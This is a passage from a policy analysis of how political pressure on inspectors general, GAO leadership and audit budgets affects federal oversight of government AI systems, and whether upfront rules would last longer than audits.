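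Leaving a post empty can weaken an office too. Federal law limits how long an acting official can fill a job that requires Senate confirmation. In September 2026, GAO reported in *Violation of the Time Limit Imposed by the Federal Vacancies Reform Act* that the Education Department had exceeded the limit for its inspector general. An acting inspector general may do the job well, but one who wants the permanent post has a reason not to annoy the White House.

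### The case for presidential control

The administration's supporters argue that someone voters can remove should run the executive branch. *The executive branch needs an executive* (Rogers, 2026), an op-ed about commissioners, argues that voters can fire a president but not a commissioner, so a president must be able to choose the people who work for him. This argument applies reasonably well to inspectors general, who can spend years investigating a program that voters elected the president to carry out. There is also a precedent in Ronald Reagan, who removed all the inspectors general when he took office in 1981, though he later rehired some.

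The argument is weaker for auditors than for people who run programs. A commissioner who blocks a president's policy frustrates the voters' choice, whereas an inspector general who reports that an AI system was never tested leaves the policy in place and gives voters information they could use at the next election. In *Trump's Illegal Firing of Inspectors General*, the watchdog group American Oversight calls the January dismissals illegal and an alarming show of contempt for independent oversight, and the court agreed that they were illegal.

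The administration objects to GAO on different grounds, arguing that it has no authority over the executive branch because it belongs to the legislative branch. Russell Vought, the OMB director, has also called GAO "hyper partisan" and said that its legal opinions depend on whether a Democrat is president. GAO's work on AI gives little support to the charge of partisanship. In December 2023, under President Biden, GAO criticized OMB for failing to issue AI guidance and found errors in the AI inventories of 15 agencies.

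The Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Should Reform the Government Accountability Office for the Twenty-First Century* traces the opposition to GAO mostly to its duties under two other laws, rather than to its work on AI. One, the Impoundment Control Act, restricts a president's power to withhold money that Congress has approved. The Comptroller General is the only official with statutory power to sue over withheld funds, according to the advocacy group CREW in *One of the last remaining checks on presidential power is leaving office*. In September 2026, GAO found that Trump had illegally canceled $810 million in spending. A dispute over spending can still damage AI audits, because GAO both reviews withheld funds and audits AI, and it needs OMB's cooperation for both.

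### Who will lead GAO?

Gene Dodaro's term as Comptroller General ended in December 2025. Orice Williams Brown, GAO's chief operating officer, has been acting head since December 30. Dodaro, not the President, chose her, so she has less reason to feel indebted to the White House than an acting inspector general might. GAO's *Orice W. Brown Biography* (2026) says she will serve until the Senate confirms a successor from a list of candidates that Congress proposes.

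GAO has had long vacancies at the top before. Krawzak (2026) reports in *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down* that the Senate took more than two years to confirm a successor after Charles Bowsher's term ended in 1996. Dodaro became acting head in March 2008 but did not begin his term until the end of 2010.

The next head is being chosen in a new way. Under a 1980 law, a commission of ten congressional leaders from both parties and both chambers must recommend at least three people to the President. This time the commission never met. On November 16, 2026, Trump nominated Eric Ueland, Vought's deputy for management at OMB. In response to complaints, Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the committee responsible, said that Democrats had known about the vacancy for months and could have submitted their own list. Republicans and Democrats did send separate lists in 2010,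 but only after the commission had interviewed some 20 candidates.

*White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO* (Krawzak, 2026) describes the choice of a top OMB official as unprecedented. The conflict of interest would be direct for AI, because OMB writes the rules for federal AI, collects the inventories and is supposed to make agencies comply. Unless he recused himself from such cases, Ueland would oversee audits of work he had helped manage.

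Eric Ueland, the nominee to lead GAO, told senators that he would not be "a stooge" or "a lackey". The committee approved him on December 1 by 8 votes to 7, along party lines (Bracken, 2026, *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*). The day before, 540 former GAO employees had warned in an open letter that even strong evidence becomes easy to dismiss if one party regards GAO's leadership as partisan. GAO depends on persuasion more than most agencies do, so it would lose much of its influence if it lost trust, even if its staff worked exactly as before.

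As of December 4, Ueland had no clear path to confirmation. Raw Story's *Trump snubbed again as outgoing GOP senator stalls 'nuclear' rush* (2026) reports that Senate leaders dropped him from a group of nominees awaiting a vote, and that Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, refused to let the Senate speed up the nomination. Republicans would have to use scarce floor time to confirm him before Democrats take control of Congress in January. If they don't, Senator Maggie Hassan, the Democrat who will then lead the committee, plans to look for someone both parties can support.

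The 15-year term makes the choice of Comptroller General more important, because it would protect a partisan appointee from an angry president just as well as it protects a fair-minded one. Anyone confirmed in December 2026 could stay until December 2041, through four presidential elections. Because the law makes the head of GAO hard to remove, most of GAO's independence depends on who is appointed.

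### Money as a form of pressure

An administration or a congressional majority can weaken auditors without firing anyone. In 2025, House Republicans proposed cutting GAO's fiscal year 2026 budget by almost half, objecting to what they called its self-directed, liberal initiatives. Adriano Espaillat, a House Democrat, called the cut a reaction to GAO's nearly 40 open investigations into withheld funds, according to MeriTalk. Support from both parties protected GAO's funding more effectively than any legal rule. The Senate's appropriations committee voted 26 to 1 for a bill that kept its funding flat, and the National Taxpayers Union's *Comptroller General Dodaro’s Final Testimony Underscores Why Congress Needs a Strong Watchdog* reports that the final measure preserved that funding.

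The inspectors general had less success. In 2025 the administration froze funding for the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency, which sets common standards, trains staff and looks into complaints against inspectors general themselves. That October, Newhouse (2025) reported in *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence* that lawmakers from both parties and good-government groups feared a chilling effect on whistleblowers and watchdog offices. Whistleblowers matter for AI because an employee may be the only person who knows a system is missing from the inventory.

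### Has oversight declined?

Inspectors general are publishing fewer oversight reports, and their offices in Cabinet departments have lost an average of 19% of their staff since the end of 2024. These findings come from the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce (Newhouse, 2026, *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval*). *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* (Katz, 2026) also describes canceled reports and deleted web pages.

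The earlier testing example gives a rough idea of what a 19% cut could mean. Suppose auditors caught 30% of failures before the cut and catch 19% fewer now:

30% × 0.81 = 24.3%

With no upfront rule, the penalty needed to make an agency run the $2 million test would rise from about $83 million to about $103 million. The real effect could be smaller if the offices dropped their least useful work, or larger if their software experts left first.

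Some people inside the offices are more positive. In *Despite firings, acting IG says it's "the best time*, Newhouse (2026) quotes an acting inspector general who called this "the best time to be in the inspector general community" because of the government's focus on fraud. Colleagues on the same panel said they were trying to prevent fraud instead of responding to it. That may well save money, but it will not necessarily help with AI. An agency that skips an AI test is usually not committing fraud, and an office with fewer people and a new priority has less time to check for skipped tests.

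Still, critical audits of federal AI have continued. VA's inspector general lost his job in January 2025, but his former office later criticized the department's handling of its chat tools. Inspectors at the Agriculture Department (USDA) also began their critical AI audit after the dismissals. Under its acting head, GAO criticized the use or management of AI at the Internal Revenue Service, the Small Business Administration and the Defense Department. In November 2026, it also reported that the Department of Homeland Security had paid up to five times the value of a warehouse that proved unsuitable as a detention center.

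These reports are good evidence that auditors can still publish findings the administration dislikes. They are weaker evidence that the pressure has had no effect, because they don't show which audits an office decided not to start. A nervous inspector might also choose a safer topic or soften a recommendation.

At the December vote, Paul agreed that GAO is objective but said waste and fraud had grown anyway because Congress did not act on its recommendations. If he is right, protecting GAO's independence is necessary but will not make AI safer unless Congress also acts on its reports.

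### Would upfront rules last any longer?

Upfront rules are at least as exposed to a change of president. Biden's Executive Order 14110 lasted less than 15 months, and after Trump ordered a revision of the accompanying memorandum, OMB replaced it in only ten weeks.

| Check | Who can end or weaken it | Recent experience |
|---|---|---|
| OMB memorandum | OMB, at any time | Replaced in April 2025, with much of the substance kept |
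| Executive order | The President, with a signature | Trump revoked Biden's order; his own 2020 order survived Biden's term |
| Act of Congress | Congress, usually with the President's agreement; agencies can also ignore it | The Small Business Administration published no AI inventory until 2026 |
| Inspectors general | The President, with 30 days' notice | Nearly 20 dismissed |
| Comptroller General | Congress can remove; the President and Senate choose a successor | Acting head for 11 months; disputed nomination |

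A government that wants to avoid a public fight over repealing a rule can also choose not to enforce it. Five large departments, for example, said nothing by the April 2026 deadline and paid no fine. Hardly anyone notices when OMB fails to ask an agency for its test results, whereas firing an inspector general makes national news.

One advantage of rules is that many people apply them. USDA's staff must get a security approval for a new system no matter who the inspector general is, and some will do so out of habit or professional pride. An audit program depends more on a few leaders and on a budget that Congress sets every year.

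A licensing agency for AI, like the one Tutt proposed, would also have trouble staying independent. Since the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision, Congress can no longer count on protecting its heads from dismissal. A president who wanted an AI system approved could fire a regulator who refused. Congress can still protect the Comptroller General, but only because GAO does not exercise executive power. GAO therefore cannot block a dangerous AI system, and the federal officials who could are likely to answer to the President.

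Keeping both audits and rules gives less protection than it seems to, because one administration can weaken both. Suppose audits and rules each have a 20% chance of collapsing in any presidential term. If the collapses were unrelated, both would happen in 4% of terms (20% × 20%). If the same hostility to oversight caused both, the figure could be close to 20%.

Audits and rules would also recover at different speeds. From January 2027, Democratic committee chairs can call GAO to testify about AI without asking the President, but they would need his signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to write the seven safeguards in M-25-21 into law. A later president who supported the safeguards could have OMB restore or strengthen them within months, but rebuilding audit offices that had lost their most experienced people could take years.
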